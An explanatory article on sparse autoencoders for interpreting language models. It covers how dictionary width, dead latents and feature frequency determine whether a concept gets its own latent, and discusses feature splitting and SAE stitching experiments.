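# Dictionary size in sparse autoencoders, and what it means when no feature is found for a concept

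## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what does its dictionary size fix?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few directions drawn from a long fixed list, called the SAE's dictionary. Ideally, each direction corresponds to something a person can name, such as a reference to the Golden Gate Bridge or a bug in a piece of code. Researchers choose the dictionary's length, known as its size or width, before training, and published SAEs have from a few hundred to tens of millions of entries.

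Much of the work with SAEs is searching a dictionary for a particular concept, and sometimes the search finds no matching feature. Whether this result is evidence about the model or only about the dictionary depends largely on the dictionary's size.

A *concept* is a property of the input that a person can name, such as "mentions the element hafnium". A *feature* is a property that the model itself represents. A *latent* is one entry in an SAE's dictionary. Older papers also call latents "features", which assumes that the two are the same. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the report on Google's SAEs for its Gemma 3 models, uses "latents" to avoid this assumption.

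### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) studies Pythia-70M, a small model whose residual stream has 512 numbers per token. The residual stream is the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. In current mid-sized models, it has several thousand numbers per token.

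Neurons are mostly hard to interpret one at a time. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a one-layer language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called "polysemantic", and you learn little about the input from knowing that one is active.

The usual remedy is to look at directions instead of individual neurons. Under the linear representation hypothesis, each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, and the activation vector is roughly the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by its strength. Take a toy layer with two neurons, where French text points along (1, 1) and a mention of a dog points along (1, −1). A French sentence with no dog gives (1, 1), an English sentence about a dog gives (1, −1), and a French sentence about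 a dog gives (2, 0). The first neuron responds to both properties, so a value of 1 doesn't show which is present. But the two directions are at right angles, so measuring along them recovers both values exactly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory and its applications, uses a similar rotation to show that polysemantic neurons can arise even when every feature has a dimension to itself.

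In superposition, features outnumber dimensions. A space with n dimensions can have at most n directions at right angles to each other, so any further features must overlap with others. Shi and colleagues work through an example with three features in two dimensions, with their directions 120° apart. If only one feature is present, with strength t, measuring along its direction gives t, and measuring along either of the other two gives −t/2. Setting negative readings to zero then recovers the feature strengths exactly. But if all three features are present equally, they cancel, and the activation vector is zero, just as it is when no feature is present.

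So the packing works only when features rarely occur together. The same survey quantifies this for an even tighter case, two features in one dimension. The first feature pushes a single number up by one, the second pushes it down by one, and each occurs independently with probability p. The rule "positive means the first, negative means the second" is wrong only when both occur at once, which has probability p². At p = 1%, this rule leaves about 1% of each feature's variance unexplained. The best linear readout leaves half of it unexplained, however rare the features become. The rule does better because it includes a nonlinear step, ignoring readings of the wrong sign, and SAEs have such a step too.

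Researchers have watched superposition emerge in toy models whose features they chose themselves. In full-size language models, it remains a widely held hypothesis, and nobody knows how many features there are. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

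If the hypothesis is right, the task is to recover a long list of feature strengths from a much shorter activation vector. In general this is impossible, because many lists fit the same vector, but it becomes feasible when almost every entry in the list is zero. Bricken and colleagues tried several stronger algorithms for this problem before settling on the SAE. They chose it partly because it scales to billions of training examples, and partly because they were concerned that a stronger algorithm might extract information from the activations that the model itself cannot access.

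Let x be an activation vector with n numbers and let m be the width of the SAE. The encoder computes a strength for every latent:

f(x) = σ(Ex + b)

The decoder then rebuilds the activation from those strengths:

x̂ = c + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₘ(x)dₘ

The matrix E has m rows, one per latent. Latent i is active on a token when fᵢ(x) is above zero, and row i and the offset bᵢ determine when this happens. The function σ sets low values to zero; the simplest choice, the ReLU, zeroes everything negative. The vector dᵢ is the decoder direction that latent i adds to the reconstruction when it is active, and c is a constant offset. Each latent therefore pairs one detector with one direction, and the dictionary can hold at most m such pairs.

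Training adjusts all of these weights to make a loss as small as possible, averaged over a very large number of tokens. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, who trained SAEs on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, used this one:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the squared distance between the real activation and the reconstruction, so minimizing it makes the reconstruction more accurate. The second term grows with the total strength of the latents, so minimizing it favors representing each token with few, weakly active latents. The constant λ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. The second term includes the length ‖dᵢ‖ because training could otherwise shrink the strengths and lengthen the directions to match, which would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

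Neither term in the loss refers to concepts. The SAE is trained without labels, and a latent that tracks a nameable concept is a by-product of compressing activations well. The compression is also lossy, and the part of x that the output x̂ fails to reproduce is the reconstruction error. This error could be substantial for the Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs, since Templeton and colleagues report only that the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

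### Sparsity and dead latents

There are three common ways to keep the number of active latents low.

- The L1 penalty is the second term of the loss above; it charges for the summed strengths, with the side effect of pushing down the strength of latents that ought to be firing.
- TopK keeps the k strongest latents and sets the rest to zero.
- JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold and zeroes anything below it, usually with a penalty on how many latents are active in place of one on how strong they are.

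The standard measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active on one token. It was below 300 for all of Templeton and colleagues' SAEs. McDougall and colleagues released SAEs with L0 targets from 10 to 150, and *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen models, has versions at 50 and 100. In an SAE with 32,000 latents and an L0 of 50, about one latent in 640 is active on a typical token.

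Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. By that test, about 2% of latents were dead in their SAE with 1 million latents, 35% in the one with 4 million and 65% in the one with 34 million. The largest dictionary therefore had only about 12 million alive latents that matter for a search. Because the test depends on the sample, a latent for something that turns up once in a hundred million tokens would probably be counted as dead.

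Dead latents are largely a training problem. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset them, pointing their encoder weights at examples that the SAE was reconstructing badly. Shi and colleagues report that Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 in which only 7% were dead, compared with as many as 90% in wide SAEs trained without any countermeasure. Dictionary sizes reported by different groups are therefore not directly comparable, and the number of alive latents is a better measure when it is published.

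### What the width is, and how wide published SAEs are

The width is a hyperparameter, which means that the researcher chooses it and training does not change it. Cunningham and colleagues set it as a multiple of the length of the activation vector, and in one of their main comparisons that multiple was 2. Most of the *Qwen-Scope* dictionaries use 16, and a few use 64.

The width of an SAE is chosen by whoever trains it, so an SAE with a million latents does not show that the model has about a million features. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on the same 512-neuron layer at widths from 512 to 131,072. The layer was identical every time, so the width, which varied 256-fold, cannot be a property of the layer. Shi and colleagues use one symbol for the width and another for the unknown number of features. They also cite a caution in Google's original Gemma Scope release that many latents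 probably overlap, so even 30 million latents would not establish that there are 30 million features.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue against the conjecture that an SAE with a large enough dictionary would find the true list of features, an idea they trace to Bricken and colleagues. They consider the choice of dictionary size subjective and recommend that researchers try several sizes to see which suits the task.

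Leask and colleagues' SAEs are at the narrow end of the usual range. They used eight on one layer of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. At the wide end, the largest of the Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs has 33,554,432. The open suites of 2025 and 2026 have much smaller dictionaries than that. *Gemma Scope 2* ranges from 16,000 latents to about a million, but its million-latent SAEs are available only for the residual stream at four layers of each model. *Qwen-Scope* goes up to 128,000, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) evaluates dictionaries of 16,000 and 65,000 on another set of Qwen models. Someone searching an open model today will usually use these narrower dictionaries, which tend to lack latents for rarer concepts.

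### How a person searches for a concept

To look for a concept, the researcher runs text containing it through the model, lists the latents that fire, and reads their labels. Templeton and colleagues did this for whole families of concepts. For Richard Feynman, they gave the model the prompt "The physicist Richard Feynman", recorded which latents were active on the final token, and kept the five strongest. A language model then wrote an explanation of what each of the five fires on, and a human rater judged whether any explanation singled out Feynman. An explanation about mid-20th-century physicists and *especially* Feynman barely counted, and one about mid-20th-century physicists such as Feynman did not.

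The labels are not always reliable. In the automated procedure that Cunningham and colleagues used, a language model reads samples of text on which the latent fires and writes a description. It then uses the description to predict how strongly the latent will fire on other text. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. One latent was labelled as firing on the letter W and words beginning with it, and that label scored 0.55. Another latent's label, "actions performed by a subject or object", scored −0.11, a slight negative correlation.

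Testing a latent on more prompts can make its label more precise. Templeton and colleagues found a latent that fired on a misspelt variable name in Python code, so it might have detected typos or Python bugs. It did not fire on the same misspelling in English prose, but it did fire on similar bugs in C and Scheme and on division by zero. They concluded that it tracks errors in code generally.

Finding latents for a behaviour requires a prompt that contains it. To find latents connected with refusal, He and colleagues wrote an exchange in which a user asks for a guide to hacking a computer and the assistant declines. They kept only the activations on the assistant's tokens and chose candidates by how often and how strongly each latent fired there. Users can also browse latents without writing prompts. Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, a download page for some of the Gemma 3 SAEs, directs users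 to Neuronpedia, a website where they can look through the latents at different widths.

### Four statements that are easy to confuse

Suppose a researcher runs such a search on a sentence about hafnium, and none of the returned labels relates to hafnium. The researcher might naturally report that "there is no hafnium feature," which could mean any of the following.

1. *The dictionary has no latent for the concept.* Of the m latents in this SAE, none responds specifically to hafnium on any input. This is a claim about one trained SAE.

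2. *The latent exists but is silent on this input.* Some latent i does respond to hafnium in other text, but fᵢ(x) = 0 on the tokens that the researcher looked at. This is a claim about one latent and one piece of text.

3. *The model does not represent the concept.* No way of reading the activations, with or without an SAE, predicts whether the text mentions hafnium any better than a guess that ignores the activations. This is the negation of what Shi and colleagues treat as the weakest claim one can make about a feature, that some decoder does beat such a guess. It is a claim about the model, and a careful version names the layer.

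4. *The model represents the concept but does not use it here.* The activations carry the information that the text mentions hafnium, but altering that information would leave the model's output on this input as it was. "Use" is a causal notion, and the test for it is an intervention. When Templeton and colleagues forced their code-error latent to a high value on a program with no bug, for example, the model produced an error message.

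## Which concepts get their own latent at a given width?

If a language model represents hafnium but an SAE for that model has no hafnium latent, a likely explanation is that the SAE is too narrow. A latent can lower the training loss only on tokens where it fires, so a latent for a rare concept barely changes the average loss. During training, that latent therefore tends to end up representing something more common.

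### The allocation model

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) present a simple model of SAE training in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. They assume that an activation is a sum of features, that each latent responds to only one feature, and that the directions of different features are orthogonal. The loss on a token is then the sum of separate losses for the features present on it, and training reduces to allocating latents among the features. They adopt the last two assumptions for convenience and acknowledge that real SAEs violate them.

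In the simplest case, every feature is either absent or present with a strength of exactly 1. If a feature has no latent, the SAE leaves it out of the reconstruction, which adds 1 to the squared error each time the feature occurs. If it has a latent, the SAE reconstructs it perfectly, and the only loss is the sparsity penalty, λ. So a feature present on a fraction p of tokens adds p to the average loss without a latent and λp with one. The first latent for a feature therefore lowers the loss by p(1 − λ), and a second doesn't lower it further. As long as λ is below 1, this reduction grows with p, so the best use of N latents is one for each of the N most frequent features.

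Take four concepts, two latents and λ = 0.1:

| Concept present on | Loss without a latent | Loss with a latent | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of tokens | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 5% of tokens | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.045 |
| 1% of tokens | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.009 |
| 0.1% of tokens | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.0009 |

The best allocation gives the latents to the first two concepts, for a loss of 0.01 + 0.005 + 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.026. Moving the second latent from the 5% concept to the 0.1% concept raises the loss to 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.01 + 0.0001 = 0.0701, nearly three times as much. The best allocation therefore leaves out the rarest concept even though it has a clean direction of its own and an SAE with four latents would include it.

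The example also shows that an SAE can reconstruct its inputs well while missing rare concepts. With no latents, the squared error would be 0.161. Missing the two rarer concepts leaves an error of 0.011, about 7% of that, so the SAE looks 93% accurate while lacking half of the concepts. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) criticizes squared error in general for the same reason, and proposes measuring the error separately for each feature and then averaging. By that measure, the SAE in the example would have an error of 50%. In synthetic data with very unequal feature frequencies, the per-feature error tracked how consistently SAEs recovered the same dictionary, but ordinary squared error did not.

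With a long list of features, the allocation model also predicts how the loss falls as the SAE gets wider. Number the features from most to least frequent, and suppose that their frequencies follow a power law:

pᵢ = c · i^−(1+α)

Write head(N) for the summed frequencies of the first N features and tail(N) for the summed frequencies of all the others. The first N features have latents and the others do not, so the loss is

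L(N) = λ · head(N) + tail(N)

The head and the tail together always add up to the same total, P, which gives

L(N) = λP + (1 − λ) · tail(N)

For large N, an integral approximates the tail:

tail(N) ≈ ∫ c · x^−(1+α) dx, from N to infinity, = (c/α) · N^−α

The loss cannot fall below the first term, λP, however wide the SAE is. The rest of the loss falls as N^−α. For example, if α is 0.5, an SAE needs four times as many latents to halve that part.

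SAEs on real networks show power laws of this kind. This supports the allocation model only weakly, because Michaud and colleagues show that the same kind of curve can arise when an SAE uses many latents for a few features that vary along several dimensions.

The value of α is also uncertain. Michaud and colleagues tried to estimate it from how often the latents in Google's Gemma Scope SAEs fire. They ranked the latents by firing rate and found that, between ranks 100 and 10,000, the rate fell as rank to the power −0.74 in an SAE with 16,000 latents and −0.57 in one with 32,000. They take this to imply an α of about 0.5 to 0.7, but this looks like a mistake, because they define the exponent as −(1 + α), which would make α negative here. A negative α can't hold for an infinite list of features, because the frequencies would add up to infinity. Either the frequencies fall faster further down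 the list, or the firing rates of latents are a poor estimate of the frequencies of features. Michaud and colleagues warn of the second possibility, since real latents don't correspond one-to-one with features.

### Strength should matter as well as frequency

All features in this version of the allocation model are equally strong, but real features may differ in strength. The extension below is not in Michaud and colleagues' paper, but it follows directly from using squared error. If a feature is present with probability p and has strength s when present, leaving it out adds s² to the squared error each time it appears, or ps² on average. With a penalty of λ per active latent, giving the feature its own latent reduces the average loss by p(s² − λ).

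A rare concept can therefore get a latent before a more common one if it is strong enough. Suppose the 0.1% concept in the example has strength 10 and the others still have strength 1. Its latent saves 0.001 × 99.9 = 0.0999, compared with 0.09 for the concept on 10% of tokens, so the rarest concept should get the first latent.

There is little direct evidence on how much this matters in practice. *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (2025) describes synthetic data in which some features are rare and strong (on 2% of samples, with a typical strength of 1) and others are common and weak (on 20%, with a typical strength of 0.2). The value of ps² is 0.02 for each rare feature and 0.008 for each common one. The paper predicts that the rare, strong features will dominate in a BatchTopK SAE, which keeps the strongest latents across a whole batch of inputs. This prediction is about which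 latents stay active on a given batch, so it is only indirect evidence about which features get a latent.

For language models, researchers can estimate a concept's frequency by counting words, but they have no equally easy way to measure its strength before training an SAE. Most of the evidence is therefore about frequency.

### The completeness experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet

In the best-known test, Templeton and colleagues checked which concepts had latents in their three SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet. They tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. For each concept, they used the search method described above in the Richard Feynman example, with a person judging the labels of the five strongest latents. They favoured single-word names with few other meanings, and picked names that ranged from very common to very rare.

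To estimate each concept's frequency, they counted how often its name appeared, with a space on either side, in text similar to the SAEs' training data. This count is crude because a search for the element lead also finds the verb, and a search for any name misses passages that describe the thing without naming it.

Frequency predicted the results well. The SAEs almost always had a latent for elements that the text mentions often, and had none for elements that it mentions rarely or never. When Templeton and colleagues plotted the chance of finding a latent against the logarithm of the frequency, each SAE produced an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid), and wider SAEs had latents for rarer concepts. The frequency at which a latent became likely was similar across the four categories, so the pattern isn't specific to chemical elements.

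For each SAE, the chance of finding a latent passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one over the number of alive latents. The dead shares from the previous section give these approximate values:

| Latents in the SAE | Dead | Alive | One over the number alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | once in 1.0 million tokens |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | once in 2.7 million tokens |
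| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million | once in 12 million tokens |

When Templeton and colleagues rescaled the frequencies by the number of alive latents, the three curves roughly overlapped. So you can estimate whether a concept has a latent mainly by multiplying its frequency by the number of alive latents. A latent is likely if the product is well above 1 and unlikely if it is well below 1.

For a name that occurs once in five million tokens, the product is about 0.2 for the narrowest SAE, 0.5 for the middle one and 2.3 for the widest. You would expect the narrowest to lack a latent for the name, the widest to have one, and the middle one to be near the threshold. A researcher who searched only the narrowest SAE would therefore learn almost nothing from failing to find a latent for the name.

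If the rule also held for a dictionary of 16,000 latents, the smallest size in Google's Gemma Scope 2, a concept would need to occur about once in 16,000 tokens (roughly 12,000 words of English) to have an even chance of getting its own latent, even if every latent were alive. Most named people, places and chemicals are far rarer than that. This estimate extrapolates the rule to a different model, a different type of SAE and a much smaller width.

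#### How well does the allocation model fit?

The allocation model explains why the threshold should depend on the number of alive latents. If N latents go to the N most frequent features, the threshold is the frequency of the Nth feature, the rarest one with a latent. Under Zipf's law, a pattern common in word counts, the nth most common item occurs about 1/n as often as the most common one. If feature frequencies follow this law, the threshold is proportional to 1/N, as in the experiment. Templeton and colleagues also speculate about a link with Zipf's law.

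The same reasoning gives a rough check on α, which is 0 under Zipf's law. If α were 0.5, an 11-fold increase in alive latents would lower the threshold about 38-fold, and the curves would still be far apart after rescaling by the number of alive latents. Their overlap suggests α is close to zero, at least over this range and for this sort of concept.

The shape of the curve fits the allocation model less well. With features of equal strength, the model predicts a sharp cutoff, with a latent for every concept above the threshold and none for those below it, but the real curve is gradual. Some of the blur must come from the measurements, since the word counts are crude and the human judge had to decide which labels were specific enough. Differences in feature strength could also contribute.

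Chance also affects which concepts get their own latent. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compares nine SAEs trained on the same layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Each had 32,768 latents, and they differed only in the random numbers used to initialize them. About 35% of the latents in any one SAE had no counterpart in the other eight. A second SAE of the same width can therefore have a latent for a concept that has none in the first.

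The paper reports that many of the latents that differ between runs fire more often than the latents that all nine SAEs share. The allocation model doesn't easily explain this either, because if frequency alone decided which concepts get a latent, the latents that differ should be the rare ones near the threshold. The more frequent ones may be blends of several features, which each run mixes differently, but we can't tell from firing rates alone.

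In the widest of the Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs, the number of alive latents near the threshold partly depends on the size of the sample used to identify dead ones. That sample was ten million tokens, and a latent that fires once in 12 million tokens has a better than 40% chance of never firing in it. The problem is much smaller for the other two SAEs, whose thresholds are at higher frequencies, and the rule holds for them too.

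#### What extra width buys

The rule depends on the number of alive latents, which grows more slowly than the dictionary. The widest Claude 3 Sonnet SAE is 32 times as wide as the narrowest but has only about 11 times as many alive latents. If you used width instead, you would expect the widest SAE to have latents for concepts nearly three times rarer than it does.

*ELROND* (2026), a study of image-generating diffusion models, reports a similar pattern. It applies SAEs to gradients for pictures of monsters, where the gradients measure how the model's output responds to small changes. Widening the dictionary 32-fold, from 2,048 to 65,536 latents, increased the number in use about sixfold, from 1,497 to 9,228, so the share in use fell from 73% to 14%. However, all of these SAEs were trained on the same 50,000 examples. The largest had more latents than examples, so many of its latents would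 have gone unused under any training method.

The extra latents in the wider Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs added new concepts. For example, Templeton and colleagues found a group of latents about earthquakes near the latents for San Francisco in the two wider SAEs, but nothing comparable in that neighbourhood in the narrowest one.

Reaching much rarer concepts would take far more computation, because both the dictionary and the training data would have to grow. By the one-over-alive-latents rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion alive latents. If a concept must appear some fixed number of times in the training data for an SAE to learn it, the data needed is proportional to the number of latents. Training computation is proportional to latents times data, so reaching concepts ten times rarer would take about a hundred times as much computation.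 Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all the features in Claude 3 Sonnet. They expected that finding them all, in every layer, would take much more computation than training the model had.

### The London boroughs

The frequency curve is ambiguous because the SAEs' training data was very similar to Claude 3 Sonnet's, so a word that was rare for the SAEs was generally rare for the model too. If an obscure element had no latent, the dictionary may have been too narrow, or the model may have barely learned about the element.

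Templeton and colleagues checked separately whether Claude 3 Sonnet knew the London boroughs. It could list all of them when asked, and could name tens of individual streets in many of them. Yet in the SAE with 34 million latents, the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs, so a lack of knowledge in the model can't explain why they found none for the other 40%.

I think this is stronger evidence of missing latents than the frequency curve, but it has a gap of its own.

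The model can list the boroughs, so the knowledge is somewhere in it, but the middle layer, the only one these SAEs cover, may not represent each borough on the last token of the prompt. The search could also have missed a latent that ranked sixth or had a vague label.

The concepts in the experiment's frequency curve were mostly concrete things with one-word names. It isn't obvious how to count occurrences of something like deception or sarcasm, or whether the same threshold would apply. The results also can't separate the effect of the SAE's training data from that of the model's. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) suggests that the SAE's data matters independently, since SAEs trained on a narrow subject area captured more of its rare concepts than general-purpose ones did. A survey, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), likewise treats poor coverage in the training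 data as a separate cause of failure.

### Tests on other models

The frequency curve comes from a single language model. The closest thing to a replication is *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026). It uses two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, to test the more general claim that wider SAEs recover a larger share of one fixed list of features, starting with the most common.

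Their theory makes weaker assumptions than the allocation model. Features can overlap in direction, and the proof doesn't assume that each latent responds to only one feature. It requires that only a few features are present at a time, that the SAE has a suitable sparsity, and that no two features always occur together. Under these conditions, an SAE with m latents recovers every feature whose frequency is at least some constant times the tail. The tail is the sum of the frequencies of all features after the mth most frequent.

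This guarantee is much weaker than "the m most frequent features get the m latents". If frequencies fall as rank to the power −1.5, the guaranteed number of features grows as the cube root of m, so doubling it takes eight times as many latents. In simulations, Peng and colleagues found that SAEs recovered far more features than this minimum. Their power-law result requires frequencies to fall faster than under Zipf's law. The Claude 3 Sonnet curves suggest that frequencies there roughly follow Zipf's law, so the result may not apply to that model.

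SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents were trained on the embeddings of 90 million texts. If wider SAEs keep the common features and add rarer ones, the latents of a narrow SAE should reappear in all the wider ones. For one embedding model, 73% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a close match in every wider SAE, and for the other, 69% did. More common features were more likely to persist. Wider SAEs also had about as many broad latents as narrow SAEs did, plus a longer tail of specific ones.

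This supports the basic ordering by frequency, but not the strict allocation model. Under that model every latent should persist, because the N most frequent features are all among the 2N most frequent, but around 30% did not. A match required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, which allows the two directions to be about 45° apart, so even matched latents may not be identical. These models produce one vector per text, so frequency here means the share of texts with a feature, which isn't directly comparable with a rate per token.

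Peng and colleagues also trained SAEs on different collections of text. These SAEs shared between 26% and 59% of their directions, and features common in both collections were more likely to match. Principal component analysis, a baseline method that finds the directions of greatest variation, shared at most 15%. So similarities between the collections don't seem to fully explain the overlap between SAEs.

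Peng and colleagues also looked for named concepts, using three labelled datasets of letter prefixes, places and species. For each concept, they picked the latent that detected it best. Detection generally improved with width and was best on average in the SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 latents.

One example of a rare concept without its own latent comes from a vision model. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) uses bird photographs in which people have labelled attributes such as the colour of the underparts. Very few of the photographs show purple underparts, and the SAE had no latent for them. The paper attributes this failure to the concept's rarity, and some other failures to errors in the labels.

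In all of these cases, nobody has a full list of the features the model uses. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, avoid this problem by generating artificial activations from 16,384 features of their own. The most common feature has a base probability of 40% per sample and the rarest 0.05%. They train SAEs with only 4,096 latents because they expect that SAEs for language models also have fewer latents than the model has features.

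According to the allocation model, such an SAE should have one clean latent for each of the 4,096 most common features. None of the tested SAEs came close. Each latent was scored on how well it detected its best-matching feature, using F1, a measure that penalizes both false alarms and misses and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The best type of SAE averaged about 0.88. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on labelled examples of one feature, averaged 0.974 on the same 4,096 features, so the information needed to detect those features was available.

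Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute part of the shortfall to width. When an SAE has fewer latents than there are features, it can often lower its squared error by mixing several related features into one latent. Features without their own latent can therefore alter the latents of features that have one.

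## What else does a wider dictionary spend its latents on?

In the allocation model, each latent added to an SAE goes to the most common feature that still lacks one. In real SAEs, some of the added latents go to concepts that a narrower dictionary already covers, because splitting or combining those concepts can also lower the training loss. So a dictionary with ten times as many latents may cover far fewer than ten times as many concepts.

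### Feature splitting

A wider dictionary can use several latents for what a narrower one covers with a single latent, which Bricken and colleagues call *feature splitting*. The narrowest SAE they trained on their one-layer language model, with 512 latents, had one latent for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. That latent seemed to fire on every token of a base64 string. The SAE with 4,096 latents had three base64 latents, which together seemed to cover the same tokens, and the SAE with 16,384 had many more.

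Two of the three latents were easy to interpret, since one fired mostly on letters and the other mostly on digits. The third made sense only after the researchers noticed that it responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. Its top examples contained strings that decode to readable text, unlike those of the other two. The wider dictionary had separated kinds of base64 that few people would have thought to search for.

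Splitting also changes what a search returns. Someone looking for a base64 latent finds one good detector in an SAE with 512 latents, but finds three candidates in one with 4,096, each of which misses some base64 text. In one of the wider SAEs, over a hundred latents respond mainly to the word "the", each in a different context. These distinctions affect the model's predictions. In the narrowest SAE, a latent for "the" in mathematical prose makes general words such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely to come next. A more specific version in the SAE with 16,384 latents responds to "the" in machine learning text and makes "dataset" and "classifier" more likely.

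The same thing happens in much larger dictionaries. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet and found one San Francisco latent in the SAE with 1 million latents, two in the one with 4 million and eleven in the one with 34 million. In the widest SAE, the latents near the Golden Gate Bridge latent include some for particular places, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio. The earthquake latents mentioned earlier are different, because the narrowest SAE had no nearby latent that could have split.

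The number of San Francisco latents grew 11-fold, about as much as the number of alive latents in the whole dictionary. If every latent had split at that rate, the widest SAE would have had no latents left for new concepts. The earthquake latents show that it had some, but individual cases can't show how many.

### SAE stitching

Leask and colleagues developed a method called SAE stitching to compare whole dictionaries. It moves latents from a wide SAE into a narrow one trained on the same layer. For two of their SAEs on GPT-2 Small, with 768 and 1,536 latents, it works like this:

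1. Take one latent from the wide SAE and compute the cosine similarity between its decoder direction and every decoder direction in the narrow SAE. Keep the highest value.
2. If that value is below 0.7, classify the latent as *novel*. Otherwise, classify it as a *reconstruction latent*, meaning that it largely repeats information the narrow SAE already has.
3. Insert the latent into the narrow SAE by adding its contribution, fᵢ(x)dᵢ, to the narrow SAE's output.
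4. Measure whether the squared error rises or falls.

Of the 1,536 latents, 657 (43%) were novel. An earlier write-up by Bussmann and Leask, *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, gives the effect of inserting each latent on its own:

| Type of latent | Error falls | Error rises |
|---|---|---|
| Novel (657) | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction (879) | 281 | 598 |

Inserting a reconstruction latent into the narrow SAE usually increases its error, because the SAE then adds the same information twice. Inserting all the novel latents together lowered the error by almost 10%.

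Random variation between training runs explains little of the 43%. When Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same width, only 6% of latents fell below the threshold.

One of the novel latents fires on the phrase "make sure". The closest latents in the narrow SAE are for "suggest", "note" and "report" (cosine similarity 0.35), for "surely" and "no doubt" (0.30), and for protection and security (0.30), so none is a plausible substitute. The squared errors of the two SAEs, with and without the phrase, were:

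| SAE | "Make sure" latent inactive | "Make sure" latent active |
|---|---|---|
| 1,536 latents | 2.225 | 2.518 |
| 768 latents | 2.703 | 3.292 |

The narrow SAE has higher error than the wide SAE on all text, but the gap is larger where the latent is active (31%) than where it is inactive (21%). The pattern is similar on average across all 657 novel latents.

#### What counts as novel

The wide SAE has 768 more latents than the narrow one, and 657 of its latents are novel. This suggests that most of the added capacity went to new information, at least at this small scale. But "novel" is a loose category, because it depends on a threshold that Bussmann and Leask describe as somewhat arbitrary.

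A short calculation, which is not in either write-up, shows which latents the threshold selects. Suppose a wide latent contributes p + c, where one narrow latent already reconstructs p, and the narrow SAE misses c, which is perpendicular to p. Before the wide latent is inserted, the squared error is ‖c‖². Afterwards the output contains p twice, so the squared error is ‖p‖². Inserting the latent therefore reduces the error whenever c is longer than p, which is when the cosine similarity between the two latents is below 1/√2, or about 0.71.

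So a novel latent can still be a product of splitting. Suppose an Alcatraz latent had a San Francisco part of length 1 and an Alcatraz part of length 1.2. Its similarity to a general San Francisco latent would be 0.64, so it would count as novel, just as an earthquake latent would. Counting it as novel is right for someone searching for Alcatraz, since the narrow dictionary has no Alcatraz latent. But we can't read the 43% as the share of latents about entirely new subjects.

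The calculation assumes that only one narrow latent overlaps with the wide one. When several overlap, the changeover happens at a lower similarity, about 0.4 for three equal overlaps. This may be why Leask and colleagues needed a threshold of 0.4 for two Gemma Scope SAEs, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

#### What the reconstruction latents are for

The remaining 879 latents mostly make the representation sparser. Leask and colleagues linked each wide latent to every narrow latent with a similarity above 0.7, then swapped each linked group of narrow latents for its wide counterparts. Most swaps raised the error, but nearly all reduced the number of active latents. A split latent can do this by replacing a general latent plus a correction in the narrow SAE with one specific latent in the wide SAE.

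Bussmann and Leask also built a dictionary that leaves out most of this redundancy. They started with the 768-latent SAE, went through the wider ones in order of width, and added only latents whose similarity to everything already included was below 0.7. The result had about 40,000 latents and, after they retrained the decoder, reconstructed activations better than the ordinary SAE with 98,304. But dictionaries stitched together this way have many more latents active at once, so the comparison is uneven. One with 10,485 latents had an L0 of about 110, compared with 44 for an ordinary SAE of similar width. Still, the result suggests that much of the widest dictionary served to keep the number of active latents low.

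### Composition and meta-SAEs

Broad latents can split into more specific ones in a wider SAE, but Bricken and colleagues noticed that latents can also merge, so feature splitting does not form a simple tree. Leask and colleagues found latents in wide SAEs that are highly similar to several latents in narrower ones, and argue that the sparsity penalty encourages such combinations.

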